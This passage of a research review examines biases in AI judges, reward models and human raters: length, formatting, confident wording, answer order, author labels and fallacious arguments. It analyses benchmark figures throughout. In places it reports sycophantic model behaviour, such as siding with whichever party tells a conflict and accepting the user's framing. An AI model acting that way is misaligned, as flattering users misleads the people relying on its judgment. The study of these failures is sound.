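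The judges' preference for markdown varied widely with the subject of the question. For mathematics, Gemini Pro and Claude picked markdown every time (+1.00). For creative writing, they scored +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts, but the pattern makes sense, since headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow but do little for a story. Soumik accepts that on technical questions, judges may be responding to a real gain in readability.

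None of the five subjects was argument, so it is hard to say which score would apply to the dispute about Market Street. An argument to a council contains facts, like an answer to a factual question, but its sentences also depend on one another. A writer who turns it into bullet points may drop a "because" or an "unless" that shows how one reason relates to the next. A fair test on arguments would have to check that both versions kept these connections.

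Telling the judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced their preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. The same instruction had raised Claude's score for length, so a prompt that weakens one bias can strengthen another in the same judge.

JudgeBiasBench reports similar results for formatting. Adding attractive formatting to the worse answer overturned 12.2% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts, 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and between 20.4% and 50.2% of the reward models'. For Claude, formatting overturned about twice the percentage that length did.

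### Jargon and confident wording

The evidence on jargon is less consistent. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* groups technical terms with numbers and other specific details in a JudgeBiasBench feature it calls concreteness. Adding these to the worse answer overturned only 1.4% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but 45.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 75.1% of those by Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge. Judges whose verdicts often changed may have been responding to the numbers rather than the technical terms. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose jargon more often than people did, but not more often than they chose plainer wording.

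To test confident wording, the benchmark makes the better answer hedged and the worse one assertive. In terms of Market Street, it is as if the stronger argument said that trade "may largely come from people on foot" while the weaker one declared that shops would "undoubtedly" lose customers. Of the 500 pairs the researchers started with, 351 passed the filter. These are the shares of correct verdicts that the change overturned:

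| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model with a prompt | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | General model with a prompt | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model with a prompt | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model with a prompt | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General model with a prompt | 35.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Trained to write verdicts | 26.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Trained to write verdicts | 43.8% |
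| Prometheus-7B | Trained to write verdicts | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 6.3% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% |

The researchers conclude that general-purpose models resist such cues better than models trained to write verdicts, and suggest that the specialised training may encourage reliance on surface features. Size explains some of the gap, since the specialised judges have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and some of the general models are far larger. But confident wording overturned fewer verdicts from Qwen3-8B, a small general model, than from any specialised judge in the test. Size also can't explain the difference between the two reward models, which both have 8 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the Skywork model's result to a larger and cleaner set of preference data.

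Since the rewriting changes both answers, the result can't show whether a judge favours assertive wording or penalises hedging. The two biases could call for different remedies, because penalising hedges would hurt an honest writer even when the opponent's tone was neutral, while favouring assertion would do harm only when someone overstated their case. Comparing a neutral version of each answer with the hedged and assertive versions separately would distinguish the two biases.

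The test also doesn't measure whether the hedges were warranted. A judge could penalise a needless "perhaps" in an answer about the square root of 36 and accept one that reflects limited evidence, and its sensitivity score would not distinguish the two cases.

### When a model has to answer the question itself

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about style in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched the web for passages supporting each side. A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to answer the question using only those two texts. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave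 that passage's answer. The models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all now several generations old.

Wan and colleagues first looked for properties of passages that correlated with a high win rate. Ease of reading and variety of vocabulary did not. Positive sentiment and wording that a language model can easily predict had small effects, which differed between models. Relevance, measured by how close a passage was in meaning to the question, had the strongest correlation. That correlation held for every model except GPT-4, for which they had only 38 passages to analyse.

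They also edited the passages. Some edits made the text more confident, technical or objective in tone, or added scientific references. Others made it more relevant to the question. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the style edits had neutral to negative effects on the win rate, while the relevance edits clearly raised it. Just adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question was enough to raise it.

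One edit added six sentences that were on the passage's general topic but irrelevant to the question, and this did not help the passage win. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that padding an answer with unrelated details made it lose. Models seem to favour extra words only when those words at least appear relevant.

The findings about style are weakened by the fact that the confident and technical versions went through a rewriting model but the control did not. The rewriting may have changed more than tone. Wan and colleagues measured the longest run of words that each edited passage shared with the question. It averaged 2.41 words when the edit only added a fictitious author's contact details at the end, 2.17 for the confident version and 1.97 for the technical one. Technical language had apparently replaced some of the question's words. Since relevance was the main influence on the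 models, losing those words could have hidden a small benefit from the style itself.

The difference in task is more important for explaining the disagreement with the other studies than the use of real web pages instead of artificial pairs. Soumik's judges had to say which text was better, and a neat layout can look like a sign of quality. In the web study, the models had to say whether something was true, and could use a passage without judging its quality. Wan and colleagues also made artificial pairs by editing the web passages, and those edits gave no support to a preference for confident or technical style.

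A model's rating of an argument may not predict whether the model accepts its conclusion. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five, and the ratings had little relation to how often models sided with those passages over conflicting ones. In the case of Market Street, a model might call the argument for closing the street better written and still advise keeping it open. The preference for markdown is therefore most relevant where a model grades arguments, and the web study is most relevant where an assistant reads conflicting sources and gives advice.

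A model that moves toward a passage because the passage announces that it is about the question is also biased in the sense used here, since the announcement adds no reason for either answer. The web study therefore doesn't show that presentation is harmless, although this feature differs from the ones human readers are known to care about. A writer who wanted to influence an assistant would do better to repeat the user's question than to add footnotes.

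### Bad reasoning presented well

In the studies so far, the better text usually lost because of something added to its rival. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested whether a persuasive but fallacious argument can move a model on its own. Their benchmark, LoFa, contains 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, each built around one of ten fallacies. One example argues that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. That is a hasty generalisation, and the correct answer is oxygen. The test has three stages:

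1. The model answers the question, and the test continues only if it is right.
2. The researchers assert the wrong answer without any argument, and drop the question if the model accepts it.
3. They present up to three fallacious arguments for the wrong answer and repeat the question after each.

The score is the share of remaining cases in which the model has not switched to the wrong answer by the end. Expressions of uncertainty count as resistance. On one of the four question sets, DeepSeek-V3 resisted in 90.4% of cases, GPT-4 in 70.9%, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 69.6% and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 47.9%. Within the Llama 3.1 family, average resistance over all four sets rose with model size, from 59.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version to 70.4% for the 70-billion one and 77.2% for the 405-billion one.

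The most effective fallacy against the Llama models was equivocation, which uses one word in two senses. For example, someone might say that most of Market Street's trade comes from people on foot, meaning the number of customers, and conclude that closing the street to cars would protect most of its trade, now meaning the money spent there. The largest Llama model resisted equivocation in only 29.4% of cases, but resisted slippery-slope arguments, which predict a chain of ever worse consequences, in 88.1%. Shen and colleagues infer that language models in general are weak against fallacies that distract or distort, but their results for other models don't fit this well. On the question set above, GPT-4 resisted equivocation in 65.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 92.2%, neither far from that model's average over all ten fallacies.

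It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from the fallacies. Language models wrote the arguments using a mixture of true facts and false ones that another model had invented to support the wrong answer. When a model changes its answer, the cause may be the bad logic, or the model may have reasoned correctly from false evidence. The second stage removes cases in which a bare assertion was enough to change the answer, but it doesn't test the effect of invented evidence. Putting the same invented facts into a logically valid argument would show how much the fallacy added.

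The results show that several models give up correct answers under a run of misleading arguments, even after resisting the same claim without them. But the benchmark lacks two further comparisons relevant to judging between arguments. The model never sees a sound argument for the right answer next to the fallacious one, and a judge that accepts a fallacy on its own might reject it when someone points out the flaw. The researchers also didn't write a clumsy version of each fallacy, so the results don't show whether good presentation made the bad reasoning more persuasive.

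### The features compared

The newest judges in these studies were released in 2025. In JudgeBiasBench, GPT-3.5-Turbo and later general models differ greatly on every feature discussed here, so the effect sizes below may not hold for current judges. The JudgeBiasBench percentages are the share of correct verdicts that were overturned, given as a range from the least to the most affected judge. They include some verdicts that changed for reasons unrelated to the feature.

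| Feature | Usual direction | Size | Material judged | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Toward the longer text | Elo ratings rise from 100 to 300 words (Khan and colleagues); scores from −0.12 to +0.44 (Soumik); 11–74% (JudgeBiasBench) | Debate arguments; general answers | No clear preference in GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 with a short prompt; unrelated sentences do not help |
| Formatting | Toward markdown and attractive layout | Scores from +0.10 to +0.76 (Soumik); 12–62% (JudgeBiasBench) | General answers | GPT-4o overall; Claude Sonnet 4 on creative writing |
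| Jargon and technical detail | Mixed | 1–75% (JudgeBiasBench, which includes numbers and details); neutral to negative (Wan and colleagues) | General answers; web passages | Very small effect on Kimi K2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Confident wording | Toward confidence when comparing answers | 6–68% (JudgeBiasBench); neutral to negative (Wan and colleagues) | General answers; web passages | No benefit when the model answers a question from web passages |
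| Apparent relevance | Toward text that repeats or names the question | Clear rise in win rate, shown only as a chart (Wan and colleagues) | Web passages | Weak correlation for GPT-4, from 38 passages |
| Fallacious argument | Toward the argument's false conclusion | 10–55% of correct answers abandoned on one question set (Shen and colleagues) | One-sided arguments about facts | DeepSeek-V3 mostly resists; effects differ widely by fallacy |

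## Framing, order and the named source

A judge given the same reasons about Market Street can reach a different verdict depending on how a figure is worded, what the user asks, which text comes first or whose name is on it. Experimenters can change most of these without changing the arguments, so they can be more confident that the arguments' merit stayed the same than when they vary length or jargon.

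### Three senses of framing

Framing can mean a choice between two descriptions of the same fact. Someone arguing for closing Market Street could report that a year after a nearby town closed its main street, 90% of the shops there were still trading, or that 10% had shut. An experimenter would ask the model to judge each version against the same argument for keeping the street open. If the case for closing won 60% of trials with the first wording and 45% with the second, the wording would have changed its win rate by 15 percentage points.

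The two versions are equal by arithmetic, so nobody has to certify it. The choice of wording can still carry a hint. A writer who mentions the 10% that shut may mean that this is more than usual, and it isn't unreasonable for a judge to pick up that hint. Stating the normal rate of closures in both versions would remove it. Researchers have traced some framing effects in language models to pretraining. However, the experiments on length, formatting and tone did not vary this kind of wording, so they don't measure its effect on how a judge compares arguments.

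Framing can also mean the wording of the question put to the judge. If a judge picks the argument for closing when asked which argument is stronger, it should pick the other one when asked which is weaker. If it picks the argument for closing both times, something other than merit is determining its answers. It may be picking whichever argument comes first, so the experimenter has to vary the order of the arguments as well as the question.

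The nearest experiment varied the prompt but did not reverse the question. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected 2,205 pairs of model answers to general requests in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or called a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers then gave 12 judges three versions of the prompt, with different wording and output formats. They scored agreement with the human labels by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to the labels "A", "B" and "tie".

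The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 varied by less than one point across the prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B's ranged from 21.7 to 30.1. The same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Some of this variation has little to do with judgment, because the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as errors. In English, Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable verdict 99.4% of the time with one prompt and 20.6% with another.

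The user's own slant is a third kind of framing. One person might write, "I run a shop on Market Street and most of my customers drive. Which of these arguments is better?" Another might say that they live above the bakery and the traffic keeps them awake. These details may matter for advice, but they don't change how well either argument supports its conclusion.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured something similar in Gemma-4 4B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They used ELEPHANT, a benchmark with 1,391 posts in which people ask for advice about everyday conflicts. One of its measures, moral sycophancy, checks whether the model sides with each party to the same conflict when that party tells the story. Gemma did so in 45.3% of cases.

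Another measure, framing acceptance, records whether a reply takes the user's description of the problem for granted. The rate was 5.2% when Gemma-4 4B scored its own replies and 54.3% when the 31-billion-parameter version scored the same replies. The larger model flagged nearly all the posts that the smaller one did, so the two differ mainly in how readily they label a reply as acceptance, and the true rate is very uncertain.

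The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but framing acceptance, as scored by the small model, rose to 29.0%. An assistant can apparently take the user's side less often and still accept the user's account of what the dispute is about.

These were advice posts, which usually give only one party's account. Someone who pastes in both Market Street arguments also supplies the other side's reasons, which might reduce the slant. A direct test would keep both arguments fixed and change only the sentence about the user.

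### How often order changes the verdict

The best evidence on order comes from actual arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of arguments on the same topic from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a collection of short arguments rated by crowd workers. Each argument had a quality score from 0 to 1, based on the weighted share of positive ratings, and the gap between the two scores showed how clearly people preferred one of them. The 4B and 31B versions of Gemma-4 judged every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

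| | Gemma-4 4B | Gemma-4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips on near-ties (gap of 0.25 or less) | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Presentation flips on clear cases (gap above 0.75) | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Explicit ties, all pairs | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| No stable verdict (flip or tie), all pairs | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Stable verdicts that match the crowd's preference | 78.5% | 80.4% |

Both judges flipped less often when people had a clear preference, but the small one still flipped on more than a fifth of the clearest pairs. It flipped on 29.9% of all pairs, and on 38.5% after the researchers trained it on its own verdicts.

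The two judges have similar percentages in the last row, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves consistency. But those percentages cover different sets of pairs, because the 4B judge left a third of the pairs unresolved. Across all pairs, the 4B judge gave a stable verdict that matched the crowd on about 52% (0.665 × 0.785), against about 72% for the 31B judge. Even stable verdicts often disagreed with the crowd on near-ties, matching it only 55.0% of the time for the 4B judge and 57.1% for the 31B judge, although a small gap in crowd ratings is itself weak evidence that one argument is better.

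The judges also gave separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to resolve the issue). The 4B judge failed to reach a stable verdict most often on logic and least often on rhetoric, while the reverse was true of the 31B judge. A small judge may therefore be least consistent on logic, the aspect closest to an argument's merit.

### Noise and bias in a flip

A flip can result from a preference for one slot, or from a judge that would have changed its mind anyway. Let p be the probability that a judge picks the argument for closing Market Street when that argument comes first, and q the probability that it picks the same argument when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, then:

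flips toward the first slot = p(1 − q)

flips toward the second slot = (1 − p)q

net tilt = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

A judge that picks the argument for closing 80% of the time in either order will flip on 32% of trials. Half of those flips will favour the first slot and half the second, so its net tilt is zero. Another judge, with no randomness, might choose whichever text comes first on 32 of 100 pairs and choose consistently on the rest. It also flips 32% of the time, but every flip favours the first slot, so its tilt is 0.32. Asking again would remove most of the first judge's flips, because they are chance errors, but none of the second's.

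By this formula, a judge with no preference for either slot would match the 4B model's flip rate of 35.1% if it picked the same argument about 77% of the time on each reading of a pair. For a flip rate of 22.7%, it would have to pick the same argument about 87% of the time. Some of the measured flips must come from this kind of random variation, because De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model's output vary between runs.

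They attribute the small judge's flips on clear cases to its limited capacity rather than to the difficulty of the comparisons. This is plausible, since the larger judge rarely flipped where people's preference was strongest. However, limited capacity could lead a judge either to change its verdicts at random or to favor one position, and the flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Judging each pair several times in each order would show how much of the change is due to order.

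### Why studies of order disagree

Other studies seem to contradict each other about whether order matters. Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges tested and calls it negligible, but Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that judges favour the first answer. They score each choice as 1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, then average the scores over both orders, so a judge that picks the same text both times scores zero.

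The average for the 12 judges was +0.14. It was positive on every criterion, from +0.06 for naturalness to +0.20 for relevance. It was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and between +0.07 and +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Seven of the 12 judges scored between +0.13 and +0.48, with the highest scores going to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored between +0.01 and −0.07, the score of GPT-5, which slightly favored the second slot. A different selection of judges could have brought the average close to zero.

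Three judges appear in both studies, which helps separate the effect of the models from the effect of the material. In the table, "multilingual answers" are the answers in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. Soumik used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of model answers to general requests with human preference labels.

| Judge | Position bias, identical answers | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Position score, multilingual answers | Verdicts changed by a swap, multilingual answers |
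|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 or less | about 10.5% | +0.01 | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.04 or less | about 8.3% | 0.00 | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 or less | about 13.3% | +0.19 | 29.1% |

The MT-Bench figures are estimates based on the ties that Soumik's both-orders rule added. Those ties are roughly the cases where swapping the answers changed a verdict for A or B.

The studies agree that Gemini and Claude have hardly any net tilt toward either slot, but they disagree about Llama. The likely explanation is that Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judge call a tie. That test is easy, because the judge only has to notice that the texts are the same. When two different texts are of similar quality, the judge has to weigh them, and a weak preference for one slot can decide the result. The Gemma judges flipped most on pairs of this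 kind.

In the multilingual set, people called a tie on 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons, but the AI judges did so far less often. In Yoruba, Llama 3.3 70B almost always chose a winner on safety and agreed with people only 6% of the time. A judge that picks a winner where people see no difference has to choose on some other basis, and it can always use the order in which the options appear.

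The studies also differ in what they count. A signed average can be zero even when many verdicts change. Qwen3-32B had almost no overall preference for either slot, with a position score of −0.01, but it changed 31.9% of its verdicts when Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the answers. It chose the first slot in both orders on 4.9% of comparisons and the second on 5.7%, and most of the other changes were between choosing a winner and calling a tie. The changes weren't necessarily random, because the model might have favoured the first slot for one kind of text and the second for another, and the average would have hidden both preferences.

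The both-orders rule removes any net bias from the order of the answers, but it can discard correct verdicts. On MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, the rule slightly raised all five judges' agreement with people. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, Soumik found that the rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. When one argument is better, asking the judge again may be wiser than recording a draw.

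### Order within a debate

The turns of a debate can't be swapped as easily as two separate arguments, because a rebuttal has to come after the point it rebuts. The last speaker also has an advantage, since nobody can reply. If the defender of closing Market Street speaks last, their answer to the point about villagers without a bus goes unchallenged. A judge that favours the last speaker may therefore be rightly crediting an unanswered reason.

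Letting each side speak last in half of the debates would show whether the final turn helps, but not whether it helps more than its content justifies. An experimenter could test this by having the last turn only repeat points that the speaker had already made and the opponent had already answered. Such a turn adds no support for the conclusion, so if it still made the speaker more likely to win, the judge would be favouring either the last speaker or repetition. Placing the same turn earlier in the debate would help to separate these two effects.

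Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, studied order in longer discussions. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, the arguments from a debate as a numbered list and asked for a ranking by strength. Some debates came from an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals, and others from the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The list kept the arguments in the order people made them and didn't mark which ones attacked or supported others.

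The correct ranking came from a formal method called Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD). Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls when other arguments attack the argument and rises when they support it. Stronger attackers and supporters have more effect, so the method calculates their strengths first. If someone attacks the claim that Market Street depends on people on foot, and a third speaker refutes the attack, the claim loses less weight than if the attack had gone unanswered.

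With a plain instruction, the models' rankings hardly matched QuAD's on the online debates, with an average rank correlation of 0.11 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation rose to 0.46 when the prompt contained three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Sanayei and colleagues report strong biases related to the order of the arguments, which the more elaborate prompts reduced. They also report that the rankings got worse when they disrupted the flow of the discussion.

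This may not be a bias about merit. All arguments start with the same weight, so QuAD's ranking depends only on which arguments attack or support which others, not on how good the reasons are. Replies come after what they answer, so an argument made near the end has had less chance to be attacked, and position in the debate is therefore related to the correct ranking. The task also has no winning side and no closing speech, so it doesn't directly test whether judges favour whoever speaks last.

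### The named source

Labels that name a source can be tested more cleanly. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate comments on news articles for logical accuracy, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The researchers told each person that all the comments came from one kind of author (a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance) or named no author. The comments were the same under every label, and people had written all of them with AI assistance.

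The label made little difference to how people rated sound comments, which averaged 3.84. It made a large difference to the fallacious ones:

| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

People rated comments with an AI label about the same as comments with no label, but they were more lenient toward bad reasoning when they thought a human was mainly responsible for it. They also worked faster under the two more trusted labels, averaging about 25 minutes compared with 28 under the others. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied more on the label and less on the reasoning.

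GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels, and the labels affected their ratings much less than they affected people's. The label had a small overall effect on the models, accounting for about 2% of the variation left after other factors, compared with 12% for people. But no two labels differed reliably once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and the label did not change how strongly the models penalised fallacies. The models differed much more in how well they recognised bad reasoning. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude.

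Agreement with people would be the wrong standard here, because a judge that copied the people who saw the "human" label would have to become more lenient toward fallacies. A reward model trained on such people's preferences could also pick up the label's influence.

The models may not be as steady with every kind of source. A label saying that a human wrote something is different from one naming a professor or a county engineer, and Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which signs of authority could sway model judges as well as people. Also, no one in the study compared two comments with different labels. A shift too small to matter on a five-point scale could still decide between two close arguments, particularly if one carries an expert's name and the other a stranger's. An experimenter could measure this by attaching the two names to the Market Street arguments, then swapping the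 names and, separately, the order.

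## What human raters reward

The most familiar explanation of these biases starts with the people who label preference data. It makes three claims:

1. Raters favour a rhetorical feature for reasons other than merit.
2. Their labels record this preference.
3. A model trained on the labels learns it.

Researchers can test whether people have such preferences through experiments on readers, and can check existing datasets to see whether the preferences reach the labels. Whether a model then learns them depends on its training, and a model could also acquire a bias that its raters never had. Jargon may be an example, since the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose it far more often than their raters did.

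### Style in debates with a known culprit

The detective debates that Liu and colleagues ran at Brown University are the most direct test of whether style influences human readers. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the styled side.

Participants had to spend a minimum time on each of the six turns and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit, so they had good reason to judge carefully. Someone labelling the Market Street arguments could not earn such a bonus, because nobody could check the answer. The debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but not invent any.

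The researchers made one plain debate and 16 styled ones for each of the four stories, applying each style twice to each side. A total of 369 people judged the 68 debates.

| Style | What changed | Shift toward the styled side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Where earlier information reappears | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The reasoning includes errors such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
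| Jargon | The wording sounds technical or legal | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | The text is longer and has an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Jargon is the closest to a purely rhetorical feature, because the debaters kept the same planned evidence and changed how they expressed it. The interval for its effect runs from a small loss to a large gain. The study is therefore good evidence that a mixture of debating tactics influences readers, but weak evidence that wording alone does.

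The debates were also hard to judge, possibly in part because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story found most suspicious. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. Style probably has more influence when the evidence leaves people unsure, so the shift might be smaller in a debate where the evidence clearly favored one side.

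Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others. The evidence may simply have favoured the first speaker in most of them.

The 8.6-point figure doesn't measure how much style sways people in ordinary writing, because Liu and colleagues kept only styled debates that had already swayed at least one model judge. Jargon or extra length might move people less in ordinary writing. The figure is more relevant to text from a model trained to please a judge, because reinforcement learning also favours whatever scores well. But the researchers told the debaters which styles to use, so the study can't show whether training would lead a model to the same ones.

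Some readers may have resisted a style once they noticed it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side using a biasing style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. But participants answered the question about style after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

### Mistakes that a confident tone hides

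A rater can favour a style while sincerely trying to judge the content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either unsure or authoritative. Crowd-workers then marked each text for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out texts that refused the request:

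| Hidden instruction | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers reported the most errors in the authoritative texts, while the crowd-workers reported the fewest there. The crowd-workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in the cautious texts, but at less than a tenth of it in the authoritative ones.

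The researchers checked only about 60 texts per style, so their percentages are rough, and they knew what they were testing. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the large gap for authoritative texts. The crowd-workers were told to look facts up, but they may not have had time. They received 60 pence for each pair of texts, which at the median rate of just over £13 an hour works out to less than three minutes to check both texts for seven kinds of error.

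Another group rated overall quality by their own criteria and tended to rate more assertive texts higher (a correlation of 0.68). Good answers may also come across as assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. In a separate analysis of 900 texts, a refusal to answer lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did.

None of these texts was an argument, but raters could easily make a similar mistake with one. Suppose someone arguing to keep Market Street open firmly asserts that no bus serves the villages, when one runs every hour. A rater who doesn't check will think the argument is well supported and prefer it for that reason. Telling raters to ignore tone wouldn't help much, because they don't know that the tone has affected them.

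Raters reward truth much of the time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and asked crowd-workers to choose between a reply that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that convincingly endorsed it. The crowd-workers, who were assumed not to hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult. The false replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

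### What the training labels contain

These experiments show that style can mislead readers, but the labels used for training may not contain the same preferences. To find out what they do contain, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise, more logically sound or more authoritative. The researchers then fitted

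P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when the other features are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score written as a weighted sum of features.

No single feature moved the probability that raters would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase of that size from an even chance gives about 56%, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. These effects can add up. If reply A had more of three features with that weight, the model would predict that raters choose it about 67% of the time.

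Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply raters chose, though authoritativeness was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. GPT-4's instructions defined an authoritative reply as one written in a confident, commanding or forceful way that may lack nuance. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. They thus tended to prefer a forceful tone even between replies that GPT-4 considered equally truthful and sound.

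That comparison depends on GPT-4's ability to recognise sound reasoning. If raters noticed good reasons that GPT-4 missed, and those reasons were more common in confident replies, the analysis would attribute the effect of those reasons to tone. If GPT-4 instead rated confident replies as sounder than they were, the analysis would attribute some of the effect of tone to soundness.

The 23 features predicted held-out labels 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (about 72%). Labels of this kind may be too inconsistent for any model to predict much better, since Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that reward models learn little beyond such features.

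*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counts hedges, such as "I think it's", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", in datasets used to train an open reward model. One is the Anthropic dataset. Another, judging by its name, is synthetic, so people may not have written every label. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%.

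Raters chose plain text 9% more often than text that expressed certainty. They chose hedged text least, 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. These results are compatible with the preference for authoritative replies, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In another part of the study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

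Raters penalised hedging only slightly. The percentages above imply that they rejected about 53% of the hedged texts, where no preference would give 50%. But the reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Newer reward models also penalise hedging. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), their accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expresses uncertainty.

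What raters reward also depends on who they are and what instructions they get. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model rate how far replies agreed with the user in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed with the user more was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers diverse values from people in five countries.

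The datasets differed most when the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. In these cases, Chatbot Arena raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Elsewhere, much of the preference for agreement occurred when the user was right. This finding concerns agreement, not style, but it weakens any explanation that assumes raters share the same tastes. Preferences for lists or confident wording could also vary between groups of raters.

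### Are the raters using sensible cues?

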